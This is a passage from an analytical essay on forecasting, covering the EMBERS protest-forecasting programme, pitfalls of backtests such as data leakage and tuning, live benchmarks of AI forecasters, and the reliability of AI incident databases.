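The Brazilian protests began over a rise in bus fares from 3 to 3.20 reais and grew until millions of people took part. Ramakrishnan and colleagues wrote in their abstract that EMBERS "successfully forecast the uptick and downtick of incidents" during the protests. Two years later, Muthiah and colleagues listed the onset of the same protests among the system's misses, but said it had forecast the much larger growth that followed. The two accounts are compatible if "uptick" refers only to the later growth, but most readers of the abstract would assume that EMBERS had warned of the outbreak.

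Once the protests were under way, people used Twitter, Facebook and the news media to organise more of them, which gave EMBERS much more evidence to draw on. As a result, about 68% of its alerts in this period came from its planned-protest model. On 27 June, some 5,000 protesters clashed with police near a football stadium in Fortaleza, and EMBERS had sent an alert the day before. A day's warning is useful to people in the city, but giving it is much easier than foreseeing in May that a small fare increase would bring millions onto the streets.

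EMBERS had a mixed record on the protests that spread across Mexico after police opened fire on students in September 2014 and 43 of them disappeared. It forecast the rise in protests in early October about three days ahead. According to a timeline by Muthiah and colleagues, it then missed bursts of protest on 13 and 22 October but forecast one on 29 October and two more in early November.

The biggest miss came on 1 December, the anniversary of President Peña Nieto's inauguration. EMBERS had predicted a nationwide event for that day, but it did not name the individual cities and so greatly underestimated the number of protests. The alerts depended heavily on dates, and people on Twitter were writing this one as "#1Dmx", which the software didn't recognise as a date.

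Dates were also the problem in March 2015, when about a million Brazilians demanded the removal of President Rousseff. EMBERS picked up the start of these protests but not their sudden growth. Earlier that year, the team had switched to a new program for interpreting dates. It didn't support Portuguese, so the developers translated its Spanish rules, but the translation didn't work well enough. For example, an article from 1 February reported that protesters would return "em catorze dias" (in fourteen days), and the program found no date. The planned-protest model relied almost entirely on such phrases, so its recall fell.

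The team later repaired the rules with language experts and extensive backtesting. A backtest on old Brazilian news might well have revealed the fault before the switch. A live score reflects everything that goes wrong while people run and change a system, including mistakes that have little to do with how predictable protests are.

Other misses are harder to fix. Muthiah and colleagues divide protests into four kinds, according to whether their cause and timing are known in advance:

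| | Cause known | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Timing known | Planned events | Recurring events |
| Timing unknown | Spontaneous events | "Black swan" events |

Unions, parties and student groups have to publicise planned protests if they want people to come, which makes these the best targets for EMBERS. Recurring protests are also easy to forecast. The example is the "mothers of the disappeared" in Argentina and Chile, who gather in the same plaza on the same day of the week to protest about children who vanished under military rule. (Their cause is hardly unknown, so the label seems wrong.)

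Spontaneous protests come from long-standing anger, and it is hard to predict which video of police brutality or policy change will set them off. Muthiah and colleagues doubt that anyone can forecast the start of black swans, such as unrest after a leader's sudden death. They hope that models can detect such a movement once it has started and then forecast its growth.

They also claim that the largest and most significant protests are planned. But their classic example of a spontaneous event is the June 2013 protests in Brazil, which they describe elsewhere as the largest and most significant in the country's recent history. Their own cases suggest that EMBERS was good at following a wave of protest and finding announced events within it, but much less reliable at warning that a wave was about to begin.

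### What the independence covered

MITRE compiled the list of protests and IARPA set the scoring rules, so the EMBERS team couldn't decide that a borderline protest counted or quietly drop a bad alert. This makes the programme's results much more credible than those of a typical self-scored test.

Most of the other evidence is less independent, because the developers wrote the published accounts, built the base-rate model and chose which months and countries to discuss. Ramakrishnan and colleagues say it is "clear" that EMBERS captured the rise in violence in Brazil and Venezuela in early 2014, while acknowledging that the list for February didn't exist yet. They may well have been right, but MITRE, the outside evaluator, hadn't yet been able to check the claim.

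EMBERS trained its models on MITRE's past lists, so they learned which protests MITRE's analysts tended to record from their chosen newspapers and how the analysts tended to describe them. This doesn't invalidate a live test, but it means a good score partly reflects success at forecasting the analysts' habits.

Protest counts from two automated databases, GDELT and ICEWS, match MITRE's poorly. *Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events* (Wang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2016) compared the three across Latin America and found an average correlation with MITRE's list of only 0.22 for GDELT and 0.23 for ICEWS, where 1 would mean the counts rose and fell together perfectly. Agreement was better during large surges and for weekly or monthly counts.

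The low correlations seem to be due largely to errors in GDELT. After Wang and colleagues removed duplicates, old stories and false matches, only 21% of its working links led to a report of a genuine protest. The correlations are therefore not strong evidence against MITRE's list, but they show how much a forecaster's score could depend on which record is used. Ramakrishnan, who led EMBERS, was one of the study's four authors, and IARPA paid for part of the work.

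Saraf and Ramakrishnan later developed software to automate MITRE's job. They report that the software, with a small team of analysts checking its entries, cut the hours of work by more than 70%. They compared its records with MITRE's for the last three months of 2015, using almost the same four-point quality score as for EMBERS alerts. The averages for individual countries and months ranged from 2.71 to 3.60, with an overall mean of about 3.25.

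That is slightly below the 3.4 that EMBERS scored at month 36, although the software was reading newspaper reports of protests that had already happened. The comparison is rough, since the periods differ and EMBERS could suppress its weaker alerts. Even so, if two records of past protests agree only this well, IARPA's target of 3.5 may have been close to the highest achievable score. A forecaster can't reliably get full marks for naming the right group and grievance if people and programs disagree about them even after reading the news.

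The software's precision and recall were not as close to perfect as Saraf and Ramakrishnan say. In Argentina it found only about half of the protests on MITRE's list. In October 2015, Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela had no manual list, so nobody could check the software's results for those countries against one.

Few people outside the programme have assessed EMBERS. Grill (2021), in *Future Protest Made Risky*, reviewed 53 publications on forecasting unrest and described EMBERS as one of the most extensive efforts. The review is mainly about surveillance and whose interests such systems serve, but Grill also makes two criticisms of how they are evaluated. The first is that the line between predicting unrest and detecting it is blurred, which applies to the EMBERS lead time. The second is that researchers usually don't release the exact data they used to train and test their systems, so outsiders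 struggle to judge the results. Reed did deposit material from the IARPA programme in Harvard Dataverse, a public research archive, and anyone rescoring EMBERS against a tougher baseline would probably start there.

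## What backtests can and cannot show

Scoring the EMBERS forecasts took three years and a team of paid analysts. A backtest can take an afternoon, so most people who want to forecast AI incidents will probably start with one. One team ran one in 2025 at a hackathon organised by Apart Research and BlueDot Impact, two AI safety organisations. Its model, which won first place, forecast that the AI Incident Database would record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030. The team described its backtest in enough detail to show several things that can go wrong.

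### Three past years of AI incidents

The model has two parts. The first is a Poisson regression, a standard method for modeling counts of events, which estimates the total number of incidents in each year. It gives recent years more weight and includes a "hinge" that lets the growth rate change in 2021. The second divides each total among seven kinds of risk, such as misinformation and malicious misuse, giving extra weight to those that have recently surged. The team then ran many simulations with randomly varied assumptions to produce a range that should contain the true count nine times out of ten.

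The team tested the model by forecasting 2022, 2023 and 2024 in turn, training it each time only on earlier years. The baseline was the average of the previous three years, scaled up by average recent growth.

| Year | Incidents counted | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 7 | about 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 11 | 55 |
| Average | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The model had the smaller average error, but the baseline was closer in two of the three years. The model's whole advantage comes from 2024, when the count rose sharply. The team reasonably argues that accuracy matters most in years like that, but the advantage still rests on only one year.

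Some of the model's settings also came from the outcomes it was supposed to predict. The team put the hinge at 2021 because it had seen counts climb from about that year, which a forecaster at the end of 2021 could hardly have known. It also widened the model's ranges by raising one setting from about 0.60, where the ranges contained the true count in two years out of three, to 0.686, where they contained it in all three. It then called the ranges well calibrated. Even without this tuning, three years would be too few to test calibration, because ranges that contain the true count only 70% of the time will still contain it three times in a row about a third of the time.

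Tuning inflates backtest scores more as researchers try more methods. Suppose a researcher tests twenty methods on ten yes-or-no questions, and every answer is a coin flip. There is about a two in three chance that at least one method gets eight or more questions right. If the researcher publishes only that method's result, readers see a good backtest of a method with no skill.

### Google Flu Trends

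The best-known failure of this kind is Google Flu Trends, which began in 2008. It used searches to estimate current flu levels in the United States a week or two before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its official figures. Google's engineers compared about 50 million search terms with several years of CDC data and kept the 45 that together matched the data best. They held back the most recent flu season as a test, and the estimates for it had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

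The live results were much worse. The system badly underestimated the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009, so Google rebuilt it. David Lazer and three colleagues reported in 2014 that the rebuilt version had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and that reusing CDC figures from three weeks earlier would have been more accurate. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, the rebuilt version's estimate was about double the CDC's. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

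With 50 million candidate search terms and only about a thousand data points, many terms were bound to match the flu data by chance. Some, such as searches about high school basketball, matched because the basketball season is in winter. Testing on a held-back season didn't expose these seasonal matches because ordinary winters are much alike, but a flu wave in spring did. People's search habits also changed, partly because Google kept changing its search engine. So even a backtest with properly held-back data can only show how a method performs under the kinds of change that are in the data.

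The hackathon model has a similar weakness, since it assumes that incidents will keep growing at a compounding rate. Its range for 2030 is about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents. The "6- to 11-fold" rise is measured from the 2024 count of 215. Measured from the model's median forecast of 302 for 2025, the rise is only about four- to eightfold.

The growth model's median forecast for 2026 was 438 incidents, and the database added 467 entries between the start of February and the middle of November. Some of those entries concern earlier years, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the model seems more likely to have underestimated 2026 than overestimated it. This comparison is already better evidence about the model than its backtest, because nobody could tune the model to an outcome that hadn't happened.

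### Records that change afterwards

The hackathon test also used data that no forecaster had at the time. To forecast 2022, the model learned from the incidents of 2021, but it used the list as it stood in 2025, after the editors had had years to add cases they had missed. A forecaster at the end of 2021 would have seen a shorter list and perhaps a flatter trend.

Financial researchers have long had this problem. Paleka and colleagues mention Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998–2001. Many databases no longer hold the original figures, so a trading strategy backtested on the year 2000 may use corrected earnings that no investor could see at the time.

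The AI Incident Database has weekly snapshots going back to March 2021, so a backtest could exclude later data by training on the snapshot from the supposed forecast date. The hackathon team suggested using these snapshots to estimate reporting delays but did not use them in its test.

Small differences in the record can matter a lot when the counts are this low. The team counted 215 incidents for 2024, while Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which uses the same database, gives 233, probably because they selected entries differently. If 233 is right, the model's error for 2024 is 29 instead of 11.

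### Questions that give away their answers

Most backtests of language models use yes-or-no questions instead of annual counts, and the choice of questions can reveal the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues compare the forecaster to someone asked by a time traveller from 2035 whether humans will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet know that it was no.

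Using only old questions that have already resolved can also give away the answers. The paper gives the example "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", asked in 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so anyone tested on this question in 2025 who knows it has resolved can deduce that she died first. The paper reports that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of those in another were trivial for the same reason. The remedy is to keep a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

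Some natural questions about AI incidents can resolve early only if the answer is yes. One example is "Will an AI system cause an accident that kills more than 100 people before 2030?" A set of resolved questions collected in 2026 could include it only if such an accident had already happened.

Questions written after the event are worse. Some researchers have a language model read news articles and write questions that someone might have asked before the news broke. But newspapers mostly report things that happened, and the questions can be so specific that nobody would ask them without knowing the answer. One question was whether somebody would find a body inside a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset it came from has this problem, although they admit that the judgement is subjective.

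They also tested how well a forecaster could do using only such clues. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the earlier questions in the dataset and tested it on the later ones, without giving it any news. It had no information about what happened in 2024, but it answered more than 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing gives 50%. On questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, which people wrote in advance, its accuracy was only 55% and 59%. Most of its success on the first dataset must therefore have come from the way the questions were written.

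Questions drawn from an incident database are biased toward "yes" even more strongly than questions drawn from news, because every entry is something that happened. If a researcher turns 200 entries into 200 questions, the answer to all of them is yes, and a program that always forecasts 100% gets a perfect Brier score. Researchers can create "no" questions by changing the details of real incidents, but Paleka and colleagues say this is only a partial fix for news questions, since the resulting questions are still too specific.

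It seems better to choose the questions without looking at the database's entries. A researcher could ask, for every American state and every month of 2025, whether the database lists a crash involving a driverless car. Most answers would be no, and the share of yeses would be the real base rate. A "no" would still be only as reliable as the database's coverage, since an incident no editor noticed looks the same as one that never happened.

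### Later text that reaches the forecaster

Even a good set of questions can't test a forecaster that can look up the answers. Many AI forecasters search the web, and researchers who backtest them usually rely on the search engine's date filter to hide pages published after the forecast date.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether search engines' date filters keep out later information, using 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They set Google's filter to the date each question opened and collected about 100 pages per question. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. DuckDuckGo was worse, at 81% and 55%.

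They describe several causes. A page that tracks North Korean missile launches first appeared in 2017, so it passed the filter, but its owners kept updating it until 2023. An article from 2016 contained later information only in a box of related stories, one of which was about a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by omission. If a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and includes no war, a reader can tell that none began by 2024.

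El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect by giving a language model different sets of pages for 93 questions. With clean pages, its average Brier score was 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50%. With pages that contained strong hints or the answer, its score was 0.108, which made a forecaster with almost no skill look very good. The effect is probably smaller in an ordinary backtest, because Google had returned the answer for all 93 of these questions and the model received the leaked pages without dozens of clean ones around them.

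Filtering the pages a second time helps. *OracleProto* (2026) describes a test in which 1.37% of 10,000 search results still leaked after such a filter. A forecaster may look at 50 results or more for each question. If leaks fell at random, about half of all questions would have at least one. The real share is probably lower, since leaks tend to cluster, and many leaked facts have no bearing on the question.

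Search ranking is harder to fix. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a filter for pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. The pages were old, but today's search engine probably ranked them highly because of what happened later. Someone backtesting a forecast of an AI scandal could easily get similar help, because a search for the company would bring up obscure early complaints about the product that later failed.

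Language models also carry information from their training data. Developers usually state a training cutoff, the date after which a model should have no information about events, but they don't promise that the training data contains nothing later. They publish the date to tell users when answers may be out of date, and some dates may cover only the main body of training text, not material added during later tuning. Researchers still often treat any question about events after the cutoff as safe to use in a backtest.

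Paleka and colleagues asked a GPT-4o model with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that it was not aware of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This doesn't prove that its training data ran past the stated cutoff, because newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October and the correct answer may have been a guess. They recommend using the model's release date instead of its stated cutoff, or at least leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff. Both remedies reduce the number of usable questions, and developers have been releasing models sooner after their cutoffs.

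### Why a before-and-after comparison doesn't work

The standard check for this kind of leakage compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on later ones. If the model did much better on the earlier questions, it probably remembered some answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check can't work on its own.

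Researchers gave five leading models questions that had all resolved at least 30 days after the models' training cutoffs, so none of the answers could have been in the training data. They then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and compared the scores, measured relative to the forecasts of a human crowd. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061 Brier points. The standard check for memorized answers would therefore have wrongly flagged all four.

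Zhang and Stadie attribute this to recency. A model has plenty of information about the months just before its cutoff, which helps more with questions that resolve a month later than with those that resolve a year later. That advantage is legitimate, but it produces the same pattern as leakage, with better scores on earlier questions than on later ones.

Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its training cutoff and 0.20 on questions from after it. Leakage may have lowered the first score. Without it, the model might still have scored 0.15, or it might have scored 0.20. Adding more questions would measure the 0.15 more precisely, but it wouldn't show how much leakage had lowered it.

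Zhang and Stadie prove that, without further assumptions, leakage could account for anything from zero to one minus the measured score, which is 0.85 here. In practice the upper limit is much lower. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, so if we assume that the model would do at least that well without leakage, leakage can't exceed 0.10, which is still enough to make a mediocre forecaster look excellent.

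Equal scores before and after a model's training cutoff don't rule out leakage either. The earlier questions may have been harder, and leakage may have raised the model's scores on them enough to hide the difference.

### How a faint memory inflates a score

Zhang and Stadie also work out how much partly remembering the outcome helps a forecast. They assume that leakage moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from the probability the model would give without leakage to the true outcome, so w is 0 when nothing leaked and 1 when the forecast equals the outcome.

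The pull shrinks the forecast's error to (1 − w) times its honest size. The Brier score squares the error, so if b₀ is the honest Brier score, the new score is (1 − w)²b₀. The improvement is the difference between the two:

b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀·w(2 − w)

If a model would forecast 30% without any memory of the outcome, and the event happens, its score b₀ is 0.7², or 0.49. A memory with w = 0.5 moves the forecast from 30% to 65%, halfway to 100%, and the score falls to 0.35², or about 0.12. That is 75% of the improvement a perfect memory would give, and a memory with w = 0.3 would give 51%.

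The formula also shows that leakage can greatly improve a score only when the outcome was a surprise. If the forecast without leakage would have been 95% and the event happened, b₀ is only 0.0025, and even perfect recall of the outcome can't improve the score by more than that.

In backtests of rare AI incidents, where every event is a surprise, a little leakage can greatly inflate a model's score. Suppose a model forecasts 2% on each of 100 questions about serious incidents, without any leaked information, and two of the incidents happen. Its average Brier score is 0.0196. If partial recall of news stories in the training data raises its forecasts for just those two incidents to 51%, the average falls to 0.0052. The model then has a skill of about 0.73 relative to the base rate, all of it due to leakage. Reporting only an average leakage rate, such as "2% of the answers", would make the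 problem seem trivial.

### Two ways to measure leakage

To separate leakage from recency, an auditor needs some information from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie offer two sources.

An auditor who accurately knows a model's training cutoff can use it to measure leakage, which is how much the model's scores benefit from memory of outcomes. Without leakage, performance should change gradually as questions get further from the cutoff, but memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. If the average Brier score drifts from 0.15 to 0.16 as questions approach the cutoff and then jumps to 0.19 just after it, the jump of 0.03 measures the leakage. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. This estimate applies only to questions near the cutoff, and it can be too small if news takes time to enter the training data.

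Difference-in-differences estimates leakage by comparing the suspect model with a clean control, a second model that can't have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the suspect model's average score goes from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the control's goes from 0.19 to 0.22 on the same questions. The control's change of 0.03 must be due to recency and the difficulty of the questions. Subtracting it from the suspect model's change of 0.05 leaves 0.02 of leakage, so the suspect model's corrected score for the earlier period is 0.17. The control can be a worse forecaster overall, but recency must affect both models' scores in the same way. When Zhang and Stadie used the old GPT-3.5 Turbo as a control, the leakage estimate for one model rose to 0.055, although a better-matched control had shown no significant leakage.

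They tested these methods by planting leakage. They trained two copies of a model on the same text plus invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions, but only one copy's reports included the real outcomes. A single report per question improved the score by about 0.01, and 64 reports improved it by 0.063. The formula predicted the improvement fairly well, except on the hardest questions, where its estimate was too high. The jump at the cutoff revealed the leakage but exaggerated it, at 0.052 against a true average of 0.024. One reason is that most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the copy learned to predict "no" too often, which made its later forecasts worse.

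Zhang and Stadie found one clear case of leakage among commercial models. They compared GPT-5.5 with earlier GPT-5 models' live forecasts, which can't contain leakage. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its stated cutoff of December 2025. An archive of live forecasts is therefore useful for checking later backtests as well as for its own scores.

Five other models that had looked suspicious in the simple comparison showed no significant leakage when tested. The tests could reliably detect only leakage of about 0.05 or more, so smaller amounts may have gone unnoticed. They also required hundreds of questions dated around the cutoff, and serious AI incidents are much too rare to supply that many.

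### What backtests are good for

None of this makes backtests useless. The best ones avoid most of these problems by saving the evidence before anyone knows the outcome.

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 1,417 questions asked in October 2025 and resolved by December. The researchers work at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters. They removed questions with ambiguous criteria or answers someone could have known in advance. For each question they stored about 10,000 web pages, and the forecaster can search only those. Because the stored pages can't change, anyone can rerun the test on a new model, provided its training cutoff is before October 2025. Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoff is January 2026, seemed to use knowledge from after that date.

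The test is quick and cheap. A forecasting agent takes five or six minutes per question and costs between $0.14 and $0.55, so running even the most expensive of the four agents on the whole set costs less than $800. Liptay and colleagues also say the set has enough questions to detect a difference of 0.004 in the Brier score. The four agents averaged 0.131 (Claude Opus 4.6), 0.143 (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 0.151 (GPT-5.4) and 0.165 (Grok 4.20).

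They could also investigate why one agent did better. When they gave every model the same research notes and turned off its search tools, Opus fell from first place to second, and its score worsened to 0.153. Its lead apparently came from finding better information. A live test could compare the same conditions, but only if someone had thought to run all of them before the outcomes were known.

But those four scores span only 0.034 points. Zhang and Stadie's audits could miss leakage larger than that, so a model with a little leakage could move from last place to first without failing an audit. A backtest ranking is believable only if there is good reason to think that every model in it is free of leakage.

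Backtests are more trustworthy when they show that a method fails. Leakage and tuning nearly always make a forecaster look better in a backtest than it is, so a method that can't beat base rates there is unlikely to beat them live. A developer with fifty ideas for forecasting AI incidents could use backtests to reject most of them in a week and run the slow live test only on the few that remain.

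### Live benchmarks of AI forecasters

Several organisations now run large live tests. The best known is ForecastBench, run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute. It regularly publishes questions whose answers nobody knows yet and scores AI systems' forecasts as the outcomes arrive. It generates some questions automatically from data on subjects such as armed conflict, share prices and the weather, and takes others from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

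In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had projected parity for November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

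The comparison with humans is indirect, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment for difficulty to compare the two groups. It acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many systems enter every two weeks, so one of them may eventually pass the human score by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the answer, but the point is sound, and it means the coin-flipping problem can also affect live tests.

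Another weakness of the market questions is that the systems can see the market's current price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A system can score well by copying a good price, without doing any forecasting of its own. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) checked all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of comparisons. This suggests that the price is a much tougher baseline than the human median. It doesn't show that people are better than AI, because the superforecasters didn't clearly beat the price either.

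Metaculus compares AI systems and people on the same questions at the same time, so the comparison needs no adjustment. Metaculus reports that its spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters won the next tournament against a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The bots have clearly improved, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

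These results are much more convincing than earlier claims based on backtests. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an analysis from Metaculus, describes a system with a Brier score of 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters. About 1.65% of its search results contained leaked information. Its live test covered only 64 markets, which its developers said was too few to distinguish its performance from the market consensus.

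Even forecasters with a strong live record on other subjects may not forecast AI incidents well. ForecastBench's automatic questions don't draw on any record of AI incidents, and AI may be unusually hard to forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but says that both groups have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, both groups gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI solved one.

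## The incident databases that forecasts would be scored against

MITRE's analysts read the same newspapers every month and listed the protests that met one written definition. No public record of AI incidents is compiled this way. The two main candidates are the AI Incident Database, where editors review cases that anyone can submit, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs largely with language models. Either could be used to score forecasts about its own future entries, but both are much weaker as records of how often AI does harm.

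### From a news story to an incident number

The AI Incident Database separates reports from incidents. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident is an editor's short account of an event that one or more reports describe.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out how an editor decides whether a submitted report describes a new incident. The report must concern a specific event in which somebody or something was harmed or nearly harmed. The harm must also be something that probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without AI. For example, if a company's AI programme exposes employees' data because of ordinary faults in its access controls, the case doesn't qualify.

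The editor then searches for an existing record of the same event. If there is one, the editor normally adds a second article, a later lawsuit or a regulator's finding to it as another report, so a famous case counts as only one incident.

Editors date a new incident by when the harmful event happened, if the sources say. Otherwise they work down a list of substitutes, which includes the date of a lawsuit and, as a last resort, an article's publication date. A forecaster who names the right month for an accident could therefore be marked wrong because the editor knew only when the victim sued.

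Editors have a lot of discretion. They can count a coordinated campaign of fake election videos as one incident, as several, or as one for the campaign plus others for particular videos. Atherton and McGregor call their rules defaults. The current version, dated 1 October 2026, clarified the treatment of campaigns, among other things, so a forecast issued in September about the rest of the year would have been scored partly under rules published after it was issued.

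The choice of what to research matters even more. Atherton's research on Kosovo accounts for at least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026.

### A monitor run by language models

The OECD's monitor needs no submissions. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes five steps:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening. The monitor takes the groups that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
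2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards groups that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, hazards, where it plausibly could, and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article in a group separately, and the most common label prevails. If two out of three articles seem to describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard even if its summary suggested an incident.
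4. Another model, o3-mini, reads three articles from prominent outlets and writes the title, the summary and labels such as country and industry.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, it becomes a new entry.

The OECD's monitor runs every day on events from one to four days earlier, so it is far quicker than a database that depends on volunteers and editors. It also applies the same procedure to every country, regardless of what anyone is researching. However, the OECD warns that articles published after the four days are likely to be recorded as separate events. A lawsuit that produces news for a year might create several entries, whereas an editor at the AI Incident Database would usually attach all the coverage to one incident.

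The hazard category in OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is so broad that anyone forecasting the monitor's total has to predict speeches and press releases as well as incidents. Of the 17 newest entries on 5 December 2026, 11 were hazards. They included warnings about AI from the head of MI6, from Bill Gates and from the investor Jaan Tallinn, and Tesla's plan to offer driverless cars worldwide by 2027. Two entries covered the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, which followed warnings that AI might break widely used cryptography. Two more covered responses to those warnings, one by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and one by Google and Mozilla.

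Counting only incidents would remove most of these, but the models don't always follow the OECD's definition, which requires actual harm. They labelled an attempted romance scam in Taiwan as an incident even though bank staff had stopped it before the victim lost any money.

### Volumes and growth

In September 2024 the AI Incident Database held just over 750 incidents, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). The database's incident numbering had passed 1,800 by November 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%.

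The OECD's numbers are much larger. Stanford HAI gives 435 incidents for January 2026 alone, with an average of 326 a month over six months. Hazards add a great many more. The monitor's total of incidents and hazards was about 18,873 when its newest entry was dated 7 November 2026 and about 19,660 four weeks later, which is 28 new entries a day. (The OECD's methodology gives the daily average as 10 in one place and 30 in another. The second seems to be right.)

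Some of this growth comes from an increase in news about AI. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk on the monitor, reported that the number of incidents was rising but that their share of all AI-related events was stable. The monitor's home page says the share has fallen. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also uses proportions. It divides the coverage into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some themes' shares are growing, some are shrinking, and some rise and fall. A forecaster with no insight into AI's dangers could probably predict the raw counts quite well by predicting how much journalists will write about AI.

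The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts the AI Incident Database's entries by kind of risk, cause and harm, so its categories could be used for narrower questions, such as one about fraud. In its data, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. The tracker isn't an independent check on the database, because it also lacks any incident that the database's editors missed. A language model assigns the categories, so a new model could also change the answer to a forecast question.

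MITRE runs a site where companies can report attacks on their AI systems in confidence, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Outsiders couldn't check a forecast score that depended on those reports.

### The test against California's collision reports

California has a much better record of one kind of AI incident, collisions involving driverless cars. Companies that test these cars on the state's public roads must report any collision within ten days and the number of miles driven each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used those reports to test how well the AI Incident Database tracks events on the road.

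They compared the two monthly counts over 85 months. They date the period from January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months, so the dates or the number of months must be wrong. The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while companies reported as many as 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the counts was 0.123, so the number of collisions explained only about 1.5% of the variation in the database's count.

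Late reporting doesn't seem to be the main reason. When Abraham and colleagues shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, the highest correlation they found was 0.199, and none was statistically significant.

They also sorted each month into one of six phases, according to the level and trend of the counts. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated". The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa (κ) expresses this as a share of the agreement that chance leaves available:

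κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A κ of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no more than chance.

Small monthly counts explain some of the mismatch. Suppose companies report an average of eight collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and the database picks up a random 7.5% of them. Even with this unbiased sample, the expected correlation would be only about 0.45. The actual correlation is lower, and its whole margin of error, from about −0.09 to 0.33, is below 0.45.

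The two records also differ in scope. The database includes a few vehicle incidents from outside California and some in which a human was supervising a Tesla, and the state's reports cover neither. A comparison limited to the incidents within the scope of both records might find a somewhat stronger relationship. I'd still expect it to be weak, because newspapers tend to cover unusual or fatal crashes, and most collisions are minor.

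A forecaster could therefore predict the database well but the harm badly. The database had no driverless-car incidents in 54% of the months, so a forecaster who gave each month a 54% chance of having none would have been perfectly calibrated. Yet Abraham and colleagues note that companies reported at least one collision in every month from January 2019. A forecaster who correctly predicted a surge in collisions might also get a poor score because no journalist wrote about them.

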